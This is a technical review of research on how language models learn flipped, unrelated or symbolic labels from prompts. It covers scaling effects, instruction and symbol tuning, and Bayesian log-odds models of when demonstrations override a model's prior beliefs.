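Jerry Wei and colleagues found that small models generally lost more accuracy than large ones when "foo" and "bar" replaced ordinary labels. Some tasks needed a very large model. On RTE with eight demonstrations per class, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B stayed near chance, while PaLM-540B did much better. The two smaller Codex models scored near chance on both RTE and ETHOS, while code-davinci-002 scored above 80%. But on SST-2, FP and SUBJ, even small models could beat chance with few demonstrations, so they can also learn arbitrary labels from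 the prompt. Davinci was again an exception, because it is the largest GPT-3 model but lost more accuracy than any of the others on many tasks.

The choice of labels made little difference to code-davinci-002, which did about as well with letters, digits or the names of fruit. But when the researchers replaced every word in the reviews and questions with another word from the same prompt, even the largest models did no better than guessing on almost every dataset. The models still needed to understand the text to find a rule that linked it to "foo" and "bar".

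Familiar wording seems to make small models rely more on their priors. On three datasets, the smallest Codex model learned unrelated labels less well when the prompt used task words such as "Review" and "Sentiment" instead of the neutral "Input" and "Output", while the largest was almost unaffected.

Another experiment removed ordinary language altogether. The researchers picked a list of *N* random whole numbers, *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>N</sub>, as the coefficients of a hidden rule. Each demonstration was a point with *N* coordinates between 1 and 1,000, and its label depended on whether the weighted sum

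$$a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + \dots + a_Nx_N$$

was above or below a threshold. The model saw 16 points from each side, without the coefficients or the threshold, and had to classify a new point. No semantic prior can help here.

With 16 coordinates, code-davinci-002, the largest Codex model, beat guessing by 19 points, and the smaller Codex models beat it by no more than 9. On 100 test items, 19 points is nearly four standard errors, while 9 is less than two and could be luck. Code-davinci-002 could still do the task with 64 coordinates. Among the PaLM models, however, PaLM-540B did no better than PaLM-8B, and all three sizes could do the task with up to eight coordinates, the most the researchers tried with them. Jerry Wei and colleagues infer that size alone does not produce this ability and that the Codex models must differ in some other way. No model beat a support vector machine, a standard statistical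 method for such problems.

The results with unrelated labels favour the second explanation. Large models have probably learned the usual meanings of "positive" and "negative" at least as well as small ones, but they are often better at picking up a new rule that conflicts with those meanings.

### Do demonstrations ever fully overcome the prior?

Kossen and colleagues dispute the 2023 result. They tested base and instruction-tuned models from the LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They reject the claims that large models can override prior knowledge and that small models don't change their predictions when they see flipped labels.

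On the first claim, the two groups observed much the same behaviour. In Kossen and colleagues' experiments, large models gave the flipped label significantly more often than chance, which counts as override here. But the models did not become as certain of the flipped labels as of the ordinary ones. Kossen and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one label and about 0.69 (in natural logarithms) when it splits its probability equally between two. The extra entropy under flipped labels levelled off as they added demonstrations, so they judged that more demonstrations would be unlikely to remove it.

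On SST-2, flipped labels raised the average entropy of LLaMa-2-7B by 0.52. Entropy cannot be negative, so the average with flipped labels was at least 0.52. If entropy was measured with natural logarithms, the model gave its preferred label an average probability of at most about 79%, and a model this unsure can still reverse most of its answers.

Size did not have a consistent effect on the gap:

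| Extra entropy under flipped labels | LLaMa-2-7B | LLaMa-2-13B | LLaMa-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| AG News (topics) | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

On film reviews, the largest model came closest to treating flipped labels like correct ones, as expected from the 2023 result. But on news topics it had the widest gap between the two, perhaps partly because a larger model is more certain with correct labels, so its certainty can fall further.

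The disagreement about the first claim is therefore mostly about what "override" should mean. Jerry Wei and colleagues ask whether the answers reverse, while Kossen and colleagues ask whether the effect of pre-training disappears. The second question matters for a test of belief because a lasting loss of confidence suggests the original association still influences the model after its answers have changed.

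Studies disagree about small models. Kossen and colleagues found that models with 7 billion parameters did respond to flipped labels, though with longer prompts than Jerry Wei and colleagues used. Even the 2023 results from Wei and colleagues don't show that small models ignore flipped labels entirely, since GPT-3 models whose accuracy fell from well above 50% to about 50% must have changed many of their predictions.

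Kossen and colleagues could not test prompts longer than their models accept, so we don't know whether the gap would close with hundreds more demonstrations. They did show that models can learn something entirely new from a prompt. They gave models private messages between two of the researchers, which no model could have seen in training, and asked who wrote each one. Every model except Falcon-7B-Instruct did better than guessing, and the LLaMa-2 models improved with size.

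### A theory of why size matters

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation. In their account, a small model has room only for the most important features of its input. A larger one also covers minor features, each of which can let random noise in the demonstrations affect its answer. They prove this for two very simplified versions of the transformer, the standard design for language models.

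Their first model has a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in the prompt. It learns linear regression from demonstrations. Each input is a list of numbers, and each label is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights that change from prompt to prompt. Shi and colleagues represent the model's size by the rank *r* of its attention matrix, which is the number of independent directions in the input that the model can use. They show that the best model of rank *r* keeps the *r* directions along which the inputs vary most and ignores the others.

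They then add random errors with variance *σ*<sup>2</sup> to the labels of *M* demonstrations. Suppose that the true rule depends only on the top *r* directions, and compare a small model of rank *r* with a larger one of rank *r*′. If the prompts in pre-training were long enough, the larger model's additional squared error is approximately

$$L_{\text{large}} - L_{\text{small}} \approx \frac{r' - r}{M}\left(S + \sigma^2\right)$$

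where *S* is the variance of the labels before the errors. With 16 demonstrations and eight extra directions, the additional error is half of *S* + *σ*<sup>2</sup>. The extra directions have nothing to do with the answer, but in a short prompt they will happen to line up with some of the labels, and the larger model treats these coincidences as information. More demonstrations make the coincidences average out. If the true rule did depend on the minor directions, the larger model could do better, because the smaller one cannot use them at all.

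In the second model, each input combines features that are either +1 or −1, and the label is the product of two of them. Size is now the number of attention heads, units that each combine information separately. The best model with few heads handles only the important features, while the best one with more heads handles them all. If two out of eight features are important, the average squared size of the noise affecting the smaller model is half that of the noise affecting the larger one.

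Shi and colleagues treat an increasing share of flipped labels as increasing noise. This is reasonable when a prompt mixes correct and flipped labels, but when every label is flipped there is no noise, only a different and perfectly consistent rule. The regression model shows why the distinction matters. Its prediction for a new input *x*<sub>q</sub> has the form

$$\hat{y} = c\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\, x_i^{\top} U x_q$$

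where *x*<sub>i</sub> and *y*<sub>i</sub> are the inputs and labels of the demonstrations, *U* is the attention matrix and *c* is a constant. Changing the sign of every label changes the sign of the prediction and nothing else. The model therefore follows a full flip perfectly whatever its rank.

In the second model, by contrast, changing the sign of every label leaves the prediction the same at every size. The model's heads come in pairs whose matrices have opposite signs and whose outputs count equally, so the change only swaps the roles of the two heads in each pair. Neither model has label words with a meaning learned in training, so neither has a semantic prior that could compete with the demonstrations. The theory may explain why inconsistent labels hurt larger models more, but it does not explain why larger models would be better at following a consistent flip.

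Shi and colleagues also ran flipped-label tests on real models, using Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 16 demonstrations and five two-class datasets. They used 1,000 test prompts per dataset and repeated everything with five random seeds, which makes their scores much more precise than those of the 2023 study. The larger models again lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose, while the small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and seldom fell below chance. The pattern appeared in both base and chat models. This is good evidence that the 2023 trend extends beyond PaLM and OpenAI's models, at least with short prompts. Kossen and colleagues found larger shifts in Llama models of similar size when they filled the prompt with demonstrations.

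### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

There appear to be no published flipped-label results for the leading models of 2025 or 2026. PaLM-540B, from the 2023 study, remains the largest model of known size in these experiments, and the recent tests stop at 12 billion parameters. The 2023 result on scale therefore comes from an earlier generation of models, and the trend may not hold for newer ones that are far more capable and trained quite differently.

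Google's Gemma 3 family allows the best comparison of sizes among the newer models. Krishna Kumar tested three instruction-tuned versions in 2025. The table gives *f* for the two-class tasks after eight demonstrations, where 1 again means full reversal.

| Task | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
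| ETHOS (hate speech) | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The middle model was the most resistant on four of the five tasks. On paraphrases, resistance rose with size, the reverse of the 2023 trend. The 1B model's high values also show that raw accuracy can mislead. Its accuracy on ETHOS fell from 73.0% to 35.9%, so it clearly followed the flipped labels, despite being tiny by 2023 standards. Three models are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that resistance need not fall steadily as models grow.

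Other small models can pick up flipped labels too, including some that are not transformers. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (October 2025), Shenran Wang, Timothy Tse and Jian Zhu compared seven base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Three were transformers, two were state-space models, and two were hybrids of both designs. A state-space model carries forward a running summary of the text, while a transformer looks back at earlier tokens directly. The researchers gave the models up to 32 demonstrations on tasks such as sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection, and scored the answers against the flipped labels.

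All seven models did better with flipped demonstrations than with none, and the transformers gained the most as the number of demonstrations grew. Mamba2 and the hybrid Zamba2 gained almost nothing from correctly labelled demonstrations but did gain from flipped ones. Wang and colleagues take these gains as evidence that every design can learn new associations from a prompt.

However, a model can gain fairly easily when it is scored against flipped labels. If a model gave the true label 80% of the time without demonstrations, and flipped demonstrations merely confused it into guessing, its score would rise from 20% to 50%. The gains therefore show that flipped labels changed these models' answers, but not that the models reached override. Because all seven models were about the same size, the experiment also cannot show whether larger state-space models resist less.

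Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, reports that larger models are more easily misled, but the study used a different kind of prompt. In the main task, all eight demonstrations had the same label, such as "cat", and the test item described a dog. Of the six base models tested, which had 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, five chose "dog" over "cat" at most 1% of the time, and the sixth, Llama-3.2-3B, did so 12% of the time. When the demonstrations had a balanced mixture of labels, the six models were right on 51% to 86% of these items.

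The gap between the two conditions was widest for the largest model, Qwen3-8B, at 86 points, compared with 56 points for Pythia-1B. Both models scored 0% with misleading labels, so the larger gap comes entirely from Qwen3-8B's higher accuracy with balanced labels and doesn't show that the larger model was more easily misled. The prompt also differs from one with flipped labels because a model can copy "cat", the only label shown, without learning any rule that connects descriptions to animals. When seven of the eight labels were "cat", Qwen3-8B answered correctly 42% of the time, compared with 0% when all eight were.

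## What does instruction tuning do to resistance?

In the 2023 experiments, instruction tuning made models much more resistant to flipped labels. It also generally made them better at learning unrelated labels from a prompt, so the added resistance doesn't come from a general inability to learn from demonstrations. Tuning with meaningless labels later reversed much of the effect. Resistance may therefore depend on how a model has learned to use label words as well as on what it knows.

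### PaLM before and after tuning

Jerry Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM at all three sizes. They did not compare GPT-3 with InstructGPT in the same way, because they could not tell whether tuning was the only difference between those models.

With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the tuned models did better on average, and the smallest one improved the most. Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 percentage points and nearly matched PaLM-62B. The effect varied by dataset. The 8B model gained 28 points on SST-2 but lost 23 on SUBJ. Flan-PaLM also scored close to 0% on most datasets when it had only one demonstration per class. Guessing between the labels would have scored far higher, so it was probably answering with words other than "foo" and "bar".

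Instruction tuning made the models follow flipped labels less. Flan-PaLM's average accuracy stayed at or above chance at every size, while PaLM's fell as low as 31%. Flan-PaLM was also more accurate than the PaLM model of the same size on every dataset.

On SUBJ, the 8B model may have resisted flipped labels more only because tuning had made it worse at learning from input-label pairs. That can't be the reason on SST-2, where the same model became much better at learning the labels "foo" and "bar" but still resisted flipped labels more.

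### Why tuning can strengthen both tendencies

Instruction tuning uses ordinary label words. A training prompt might ask whether a review is positive or negative, show some correctly labelled reviews, and end with a new one. Wei, Hou and colleagues point out that the model can answer correctly without using the demonstrations, because the instruction and the usual meanings of the label words already define the task. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) argues more generally that some tuning examples need little of the context the user provides, and that training on them biases a model away from using it.

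During instruction tuning, the demonstrations always agree with the meanings of the labels, so training can reward a model for using both. A test with "foo" and "bar" as labels then shows only the improvement in learning from demonstrations. In a flipped-label test, that improvement competes with a stronger tendency to read label words by their meaning.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured the two influences separately. They gave a model the same prompt with correct labels and with flipped ones, and each time recorded the log-odds of the label that the demonstrations supported. If *R* is the influence of the demonstrations and *P* is the influence of word meaning, then

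$$M_{\text{correct}} = R + P \qquad M_{\text{flipped}} = R - P$$

so *R* is half the sum of the two measurements and *P* is half their difference. The model favours the flipped label, on average, only if *R* is larger than *P*. Tuning could therefore raise *R*, making the model better at learning from demonstrations, and still increase its resistance by raising *P* more.

Gao and Gao applied this to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba. They used 96 pairs of prompts, each with 12 demonstrations, on four tasks, including telling sentences about animals from sentences about food.

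| Qwen3-4B | *R* (demonstrations) | *P* (word meaning) | *R* − *P* (log-odds of the flipped label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| Instruction-tuned | 7.30 | 6.75 | 0.55 |

Instruction tuning multiplied the influence of both the demonstrations and the label meanings by about 2.5, so the balance between them hardly changed. The tuned model became far more confident when the two agreed. Both versions leaned slightly towards the flipped label on average, so this pair of models doesn't show the large rise in resistance that Jerry Wei and colleagues found in PaLM. The two studies used different models, tuning data, tasks and numbers of demonstrations, any of which could explain the difference.

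An experiment on small transformers suggests that the training data affect resistance. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) reports that removing examples governed by a rule from the post-training data made models slower to accept that a rule was at work, in effect because it changed their prior odds. Changing the training objective to reward correct predictions multiplied the models' log-odds by eight to ten but did not change those prior odds. The evidence for the rule could still be decoded from the models' internal states after both changes.

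### Llama before and after tuning

Krishna Kumar tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives *f*, the distance moved towards full reversal, after eight flipped demonstrations on the two-class tasks.

| Task | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| ETHOS (hate speech) | 0.81 | 0.39 |
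| QQP (duplicate questions) | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 0.40 | 0.68 |

The tuned model resisted more on four of the five tasks. The exception was MRPC, but the tuned model scored only 46.5% there after one correct demonstration, so a bias towards one label may have distorted the result. When the tasks with three or four classes are included, the tuned model had the higher accuracy under flipped labels on six of the eight tasks.

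The instruction-tuned model was more resistant to flipped labels, as in the PaLM result, but the cause is uncertain because each prompt included an instruction that used the labels in their ordinary sense. Instruction tuning is meant to make models follow instructions, so some of the extra resistance may have come from following that instruction.

The tests on PaLM, Qwen and Llama all scored the model's immediate answer. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps first, might state the flipped rule and then apply it, so these results may not hold for such models.

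### Symbol tuning

If training on ordinary labels strengthens a model's reliance on their meaning, training on meaningless labels might weaken it. Wei, Hou and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a method they call symbol tuning. It works as follows:

1. Start with an instruction-tuned model. They used Flan-PaLM at the same three sizes, plus a 62B version with longer pre-training.
2. Build training prompts from 22 public classification datasets, with between two and ten demonstrations per class and no instructions.
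3. In each prompt, replace the labels with arbitrary symbols from a set of about 30,000, made up of whole numbers, strings of characters and unrelated words. The demonstrations are then the only guide to which symbol goes with which class.
4. Train the model to give the right symbol. The 8B and 62B models had 4,000 training steps and the 540B model had 1,000.
5. Test the model on new datasets, including some with flipped labels.

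The training prompts contained no flipped labels. The flipped-label test used six two-class datasets with four demonstrations per class. Neither symbol tuning nor Flan-PaLM's earlier instruction tuning, which covered about 1,800 tasks, had used any of these datasets.

Wei, Hou and colleagues scored the answers against the flipped labels, so here a low score means resistance. Flan-PaLM scored far below chance at every size before symbol tuning. Symbol tuning raised its average score by 26.5 points at 8B, 33.7 at 62B and 34.0 at 540B, to the level of the original PaLM models or slightly above. The averages were still not significantly better than chance. Symbol tuning removed much of the resistance, but the models showed clear override on only some of the datasets, including SUBJ.

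The researchers also mixed symbol-tuning data with ordinary instruction-tuning data. A mixture with only 16% symbol data substantially improved performance with unrelated labels, and larger shares generally added little. But performance with flipped labels depended strongly on the share of symbol data. A model can apparently become good at learning arbitrary labels well before it stops relying on the meaning of familiar ones.

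### Fine-tuning on flipped answers

A more direct way to reduce resistance is to train a model on the flipped answers themselves. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* does this with its puzzle about returning to the starting point, in which "Yes" and "No" are swapped. The puzzle, called Navigate, comes from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of problems that were difficult for models in 2022. The researchers compared three ways of teaching the swap to Gemma-2 27B, a Google model:

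- **Prompting:** put the examples in the prompt and leave the weights alone.
- **Fine-tuning:** adjust the weights on one example at a time.
- **Both combined:** adjust the weights on prompts that already contain several examples, and include examples again at test time.

Prompting did very badly with the flipped answers. Fine-tuning did much better, and combining the two did especially well. Both methods that used fine-tuning improved considerably when the training and test prompts included a warning that all the answers were flipped.

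The fine-tuned model still has to solve the puzzle to reverse its answers reliably, but training may also have improved its ability to solve the puzzle. Across 23 BBH tasks with ordinary labels, the same model averaged 64.2% with prompting and 81.8% with the combined method, using about 150 examples for most tasks. The Navigate result shows that a modest amount of training can overcome resistance, but the experiment doesn't control for changes in what the model knows.

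### Does tuning change knowledge or its use?

Resistance in the PaLM family rose after instruction tuning and fell after symbol tuning. If the models' knowledge of the tasks stayed about the same throughout, then resistance depends both on that knowledge and on how training has taught a model to use labels. This is an inference, since flipped-label scores alone cannot show that knowledge stayed the same.

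The larger symbol-tuned models provide the best support for it. The table gives their average accuracy on all eleven test datasets, without instructions.

| Model | Ordinary labels, before | Ordinary labels, after | Unrelated labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-8B | 61.6% | 54.3% | 52.8% |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | 70.0% | 70.8% | 60.3% |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 77.4% | 78.8% | 63.6% |

The 62B and 540B models became much less resistant while doing slightly better with ordinary labels, so a loss of knowledge is unlikely to explain the change. They might have made up for lost knowledge by learning more from the correct demonstrations, but they scored 10 to 15 points lower when the labels were unrelated and they could rely only on the demonstrations. They were evidently still using the meaning of the ordinary labels. Comparing their accuracy without demonstrations before and after tuning would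 be a cleaner check.

The 8B model's accuracy with ordinary labels, however, fell by 7.3 points. Wei, Hou and colleagues suggest this may be a sign that overfitting had overridden its prior knowledge. Some of its lost resistance could therefore reflect lost knowledge.

Tuning that adds knowledge would weaken the inference too. Jerry Wei and colleagues allow for this, saying that instruction tuning may either make a model rely more on its semantic priors or give it more of them. If practice on 1,800 tasks taught PaLM to recognise sentiment better, some of its extra resistance came from new knowledge. Memorising the test tasks cannot be the whole explanation, because Flan-PaLM also resisted on datasets outside its tuning. But a general improvement in reading could carry over to new tasks.

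Looking inside a model is one way to separate what it knows from how it uses that knowledge. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open base models with their post-trained versions, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal states. In every model, probes could tell almost perfectly whether a negated statement was true. Several base models gave answers that did not reflect this information, and post-training corrected them. Probes also did well at distinguishing German texts written by a person from those written by an AI, but post-training made the models' own answers to this question worse on average.

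In both cases, post-training mainly changed how the models used information they already had. But in the four models where Laubrock traced the correction for negated statements, some of it came from changes in how the models represented the statements, and in one model a large part did. The study did not use flipped labels, so it supports the assumption of stable knowledge only indirectly.

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) put false statements in the prompts of three small models and recorded how often the models followed them. Some were single sentences, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", and others were short passages with supporting detail. The base models followed the single sentences 65% to 87% of the time, while the instruction-tuned versions did so only 22% to 37% of the time. The gap nearly disappeared with the passages, which the tuned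 models followed 88% to 99% of the time.

The tuned Llama-3.2-3B went from 26% with single sentences to 95% with passages. Its weights were the same in both tests, so a difference in stored knowledge cannot explain the change. Flipped demonstrations, like the single sentences, contradict the model without giving reasons, but we can only guess whether they would have the same effect.

A higher resistance score in one model than in another is therefore weak evidence of greater knowledge, unless the two had similar tuning. Comparing questions within one model avoids this problem, as long as the label words and prompt format stay the same.

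## How many flipped examples change a model's answer, and does that number measure belief?

Counting the flipped demonstrations it takes to change a model's answers is one way to compare beliefs within that model, but the count is a poor measure of belief on its own. This number is the crossover point, at which the flipped label becomes as likely as the true one. If film reviews take four demonstrations and sums take forty, the model doesn't necessarily hold its beliefs about arithmetic more firmly. A fairly simple formula for the crossover point shows why.

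### Choosing between two rules

In Bayesian updating, a learner starts with a degree of belief in each of several hypotheses and revises it according to how well each one predicts the evidence. In a flipped-label test, the hypotheses are two labelling rules. Under the usual rule "positive" means a favourable review, and under the flipped rule it means a hostile one. Nearly all the text a model saw in training follows the usual rule, so the model should start out strongly in favour of it. Each flipped demonstration then counts against it:

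$$\frac{p(\text{flipped} \mid \text{demonstrations})}{p(\text{usual} \mid \text{demonstrations})} = \frac{p(\text{flipped})}{p(\text{usual})} \times \frac{p(\text{demonstrations} \mid \text{flipped})}{p(\text{demonstrations} \mid \text{usual})}$$

Suppose the odds against the flipped rule start at 55 to 1, and one label in ten is a mistake under either rule. A flipped demonstration is then nine times as probable under the flipped rule as under the usual one. After one flipped demonstration, the odds against the flipped rule are 55 to 9. After two, they are 55 to 81, so the flipped rule is now more probable than the usual one.

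Taking natural logarithms, as in the rest of this section, turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of the flipped rule start at about −4, and each demonstration adds about 2.2.

### The log-odds model and the crossover point

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They first assume that a rule loses support in proportion to the number of labels it gets wrong. Every flipped demonstration fits the flipped rule and contradicts the usual one, so the evidence for the flipped rule should grow in proportion to the number of demonstrations, *N*.

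Real models learn more slowly than that as the prompt gets longer. Earlier studies found that a model's prediction error on the *n*th example falls roughly as a power law, *A*/*n*<sup>α</sup>, towards some minimum. Bigelow and colleagues therefore discount later demonstrations at the same rate. Adding up the contributions of *N* demonstrations gives approximately

$$\int_0^N \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}}\,dn = \frac{A}{1-\alpha}N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

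and the log-odds of the flipped rule become

$$\text{log-odds} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here *b* is the prior log-odds, γ is the strength of the evidence per example, and α, between 0 and 1, is the discount on later examples. If α is 0, every example counts equally. If α is 0.5, it takes four times as many examples to double the evidence.

At the crossover point the log-odds are zero, so γ*N*<sup>1−α</sup> = −*b*, and

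$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The table shows the probability of the flipped rule for two imaginary models with the same prior, *b* = −4, and the same discount, α = 0.5.

| Flipped demonstrations | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 11.9% | 4.7% |
| 16 | 50% | 11.9% |
| 64 | 98.2% | 50% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 98.2% |

One model crosses over at 16 demonstrations and the other at 64, although both started with the same degree of belief in the usual rule. Models with different priors can also cross over at the same number. A model with a much weaker prior, *b* = −2, and γ = 0.5 also crosses over at 16. The discount, α, affects the threshold even more. With *b* = −4 and γ = 1, the threshold is 4 if α is 0 and 256 if α is 0.75.

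The crossover point depends on *b* and γ only through their ratio, so it also stays the same when both are multiplied by the same factor. Gao and Gao found something like this in Qwen3-4B, where instruction tuning multiplied the influence of both the demonstrations and the label meanings by about 2.5. In the log-odds model, that would change a prior of −4 to −10, raising the odds against the flipped rule from 55:1 to about 22,000:1, without moving the crossover point.

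### The test on financial sentiment

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on prompts that lead a model to adopt a persona, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. They also ran one flipped-label test, adapted from Agarwal and colleagues' *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to label sentences from financial news "positive", "neutral" or "negative". The researchers rotated the three labels and recorded the probability that the model gave to the rotated label.

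They varied a second influence along with the number of demonstrations. In activation steering, a researcher adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it reads the prompt. Here the vector was the average difference between the activations under rotated labels and those under ordinary labels. Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a change to the prior, so a vector of strength *m* adds a constant to the log-odds:

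$$\text{log-odds} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

For each dataset, they measured the model's average behaviour at 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of demonstrations, and fitted the four parameters to these 725 averages. To check the fit, they left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the model's behaviour at those strengths from the remaining data. On the financial sentences, the predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at *r* = 0.96.

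That is a close fit for four parameters, but only across steering strengths. The fitting data included every number of demonstrations, so the result doesn't show that a few short prompts can predict what happens in a long one. A correlation can also be high when the predictions are consistently too high or too low, which would put the crossover point in the wrong place. For the persona datasets, the researchers checked the crossover points separately and found a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and observed values for Llama.

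Llama needed substantially more examples to adopt the flipped labels than to adopt a persona. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore learn a flipped rule from a long enough prompt, even though Krishna Kumar found no clear reversal with eight examples. But we can't tell from the higher threshold alone whether the flipped rule had a lower prior than the personas, whether each example carried less evidence, or whether the discount was steeper. Similarly, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B adopted personas after only a few examples, which may be because its prior against them was weaker or because it learned more from each example.

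With three labels, the zero of the formula also differs slightly from the crossover point defined above, because Bigelow and colleagues compare the rotated label with everything else. If the model gives 40% to the rotated label, 40% to the true one and 20% to the third, the rotated label is as likely as the true one, but its log-odds against the other two combined are still about −0.4.

### More knowledge can mean a lower threshold

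The prior *b* in this model measures how improbable it is that a prompt uses "positive" to mean "hostile", which is a belief about the rules people use to label things. The language model's belief about a particular film enters through γ.

To see how, take an ideal Bayesian learner that judges reviews correctly a fraction *q* of the time and has the right degree of confidence in its judgements. When it is sure that a review is favourable, the label "negative" is strong evidence that someone has flipped the labels. When it can hardly tell whether the review is favourable, the label is almost no evidence. On average, each flipped demonstration adds

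$$(2q-1)\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

to the log-odds of the flipped rule. For a learner that is right 95% of the time this is 2.65, so with a prior of −4 it switches after two demonstrations. For one that is right 60% of the time it is only 0.08, and the switch takes about 50. The learner that knows more about films gives way much sooner.

Real models are not ideal learners, and this calculation leaves out the discount on later examples. But it is consistent with the fact that larger models, which usually do these tasks better, tend to follow flipped labels more. It also means the simple reading of the crossover point can be backwards. A model that resists flipped labels longer on one topic than on another may just be worse at telling which labels are wrong on the first.

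*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tests this dependence on informative examples in a controlled setting. It uses modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, and varies the share of demonstrations that distinguish the intended task from the alternatives. When a quarter of them were informative, the error about the task under an exact Bayesian calculation was 50% after one demonstration and about one in 100 million after 64. The error fell faster when the share was larger, and small transformers trained on such arithmetic followed the same pattern. Evidence in these tests grew in proportion to the number of examples, with no discount, so the discount that Bigelow and colleagues needed is probably not a general feature of in-context learning.

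### Estimating the prior and the evidence separately

Since the threshold mixes the two quantities, a researcher interested in the prior has to measure it another way, for example by recording it before the model sees any evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) does this for scientific hypotheses. It records each model's probability for a hypothesis with no evidence, then shows the model up to 16 pieces of evidence and measures how far the log-odds move from that starting point. This change starts at zero by construction, so it does not depend on what the model believed beforehand.

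The same approach would estimate *b* from a flipped-label prompt with no demonstrations and γ from the later change. But even a model that is sure about the rule can favour the true label only weakly if it is unsure about the review. Suppose the log-odds of the flipped rule are −4 and the model is 90% sure that a review is favourable. It will then call the review "negative" with a probability of about 11%, so the log-odds of that label are only about −2. A researcher who used this figure as *b* would greatly underestimate how strongly the model favours the usual rule.

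Short prompts also make it hard to separate γ from α, as Krishna Kumar's results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SST-2 show. With no demonstrations, the model gave the true label 90.4% of the time. If we treat that share as a probability, the log-odds of the flipped label are −2.24. The table compares the model's answers once demonstrations are added with two versions of the formula, both starting from −2.24.

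| Flipped demonstrations | True label, observed | Formula with γ = 0.5, α = 0.25 | Formula with γ = 0.8, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 80.9% |
| 2 | 76.4% | 80.2% | 75.2% |
| 4 | 68.6% | 69.6% | 65.5% |
| 8 | 47.4% | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| 32 | – | 1.1% | 9.3% |

Both versions fit the data to within six percentage points and put the crossover point between seven and eight demonstrations. But the evidence per example is 60% higher in one than in the other, and their predictions differ on how much resistance would remain after 32 demonstrations. Testing longer prompts would help decide between them, as would using the model's actual probabilities instead of its answers.

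Unrelated labels offer another check. If "foo" and "bar" have no connection to the task, the two ways of assigning them are equally likely at the start and *b* is zero. How fast a model learns them then depends only on γ and α, and a researcher could use those values when analysing the flipped version of the same prompts. This assumes that a demonstration provides as much evidence with unrelated labels as with familiar ones, which may not be true.

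The formula also predicts that the flipped examples should eventually override the prior completely, since the evidence keeps growing. But Kossen and colleagues found that the extra uncertainty under flipped labels levelled off instead of disappearing. A steep discount could produce a similar pattern within the length of a prompt. If α were above 1, the total evidence would have an upper limit and could never override a strong enough prior.

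### A law with separate terms for priors and knowledge

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, use a formula that allows for such a plateau. They suppose that a model has a prior probability for each task it might be doing, and that each task gives some probability to the examples in the prompt. Let ρ<sup>+</sup> be the prior for the task that the demonstrations come from and *P*<sup>+</sup> the probability it gives to such an example, with ρ<sup>−</sup> and *P*<sup>−</sup> for the alternatives. After *n* demonstrations, the expected probability of the next example is a weighted average of the two:

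$$p = w_n P^+ + (1 - w_n) P^-$$

The weight *w*<sub>n</sub> is the probability that the model now gives to the demonstrated task. If *K* is the learning efficiency, which allows a demonstration to count for more or less than one full Bayesian update, the log-odds of that task are

$$\ln\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-} + K n \ln\frac{P^+}{P^-}$$

The first term corresponds to *b*. The second corresponds to γ*N* with no discount, and it splits γ into the model's learning efficiency and its ability to tell the two tasks apart. As *n* grows, the prediction approaches *P*<sup>+</sup>, which can be well below 1. A model could therefore assign full probability to the flipped rule and still assign the flipped label a probability well below 1, because it applies the rule imperfectly.

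Arora and colleagues checked the law on small models whose training data they had designed. They generated text from five hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move through unseen states and emit symbols, and used each of the five equally often. The priors they recovered from the trained models' behaviour were noisy but roughly equal, as expected from the equal mix. This is evidence that a fitted prior can reflect the mix of processes in the training data, though these five are far simpler than any human language.

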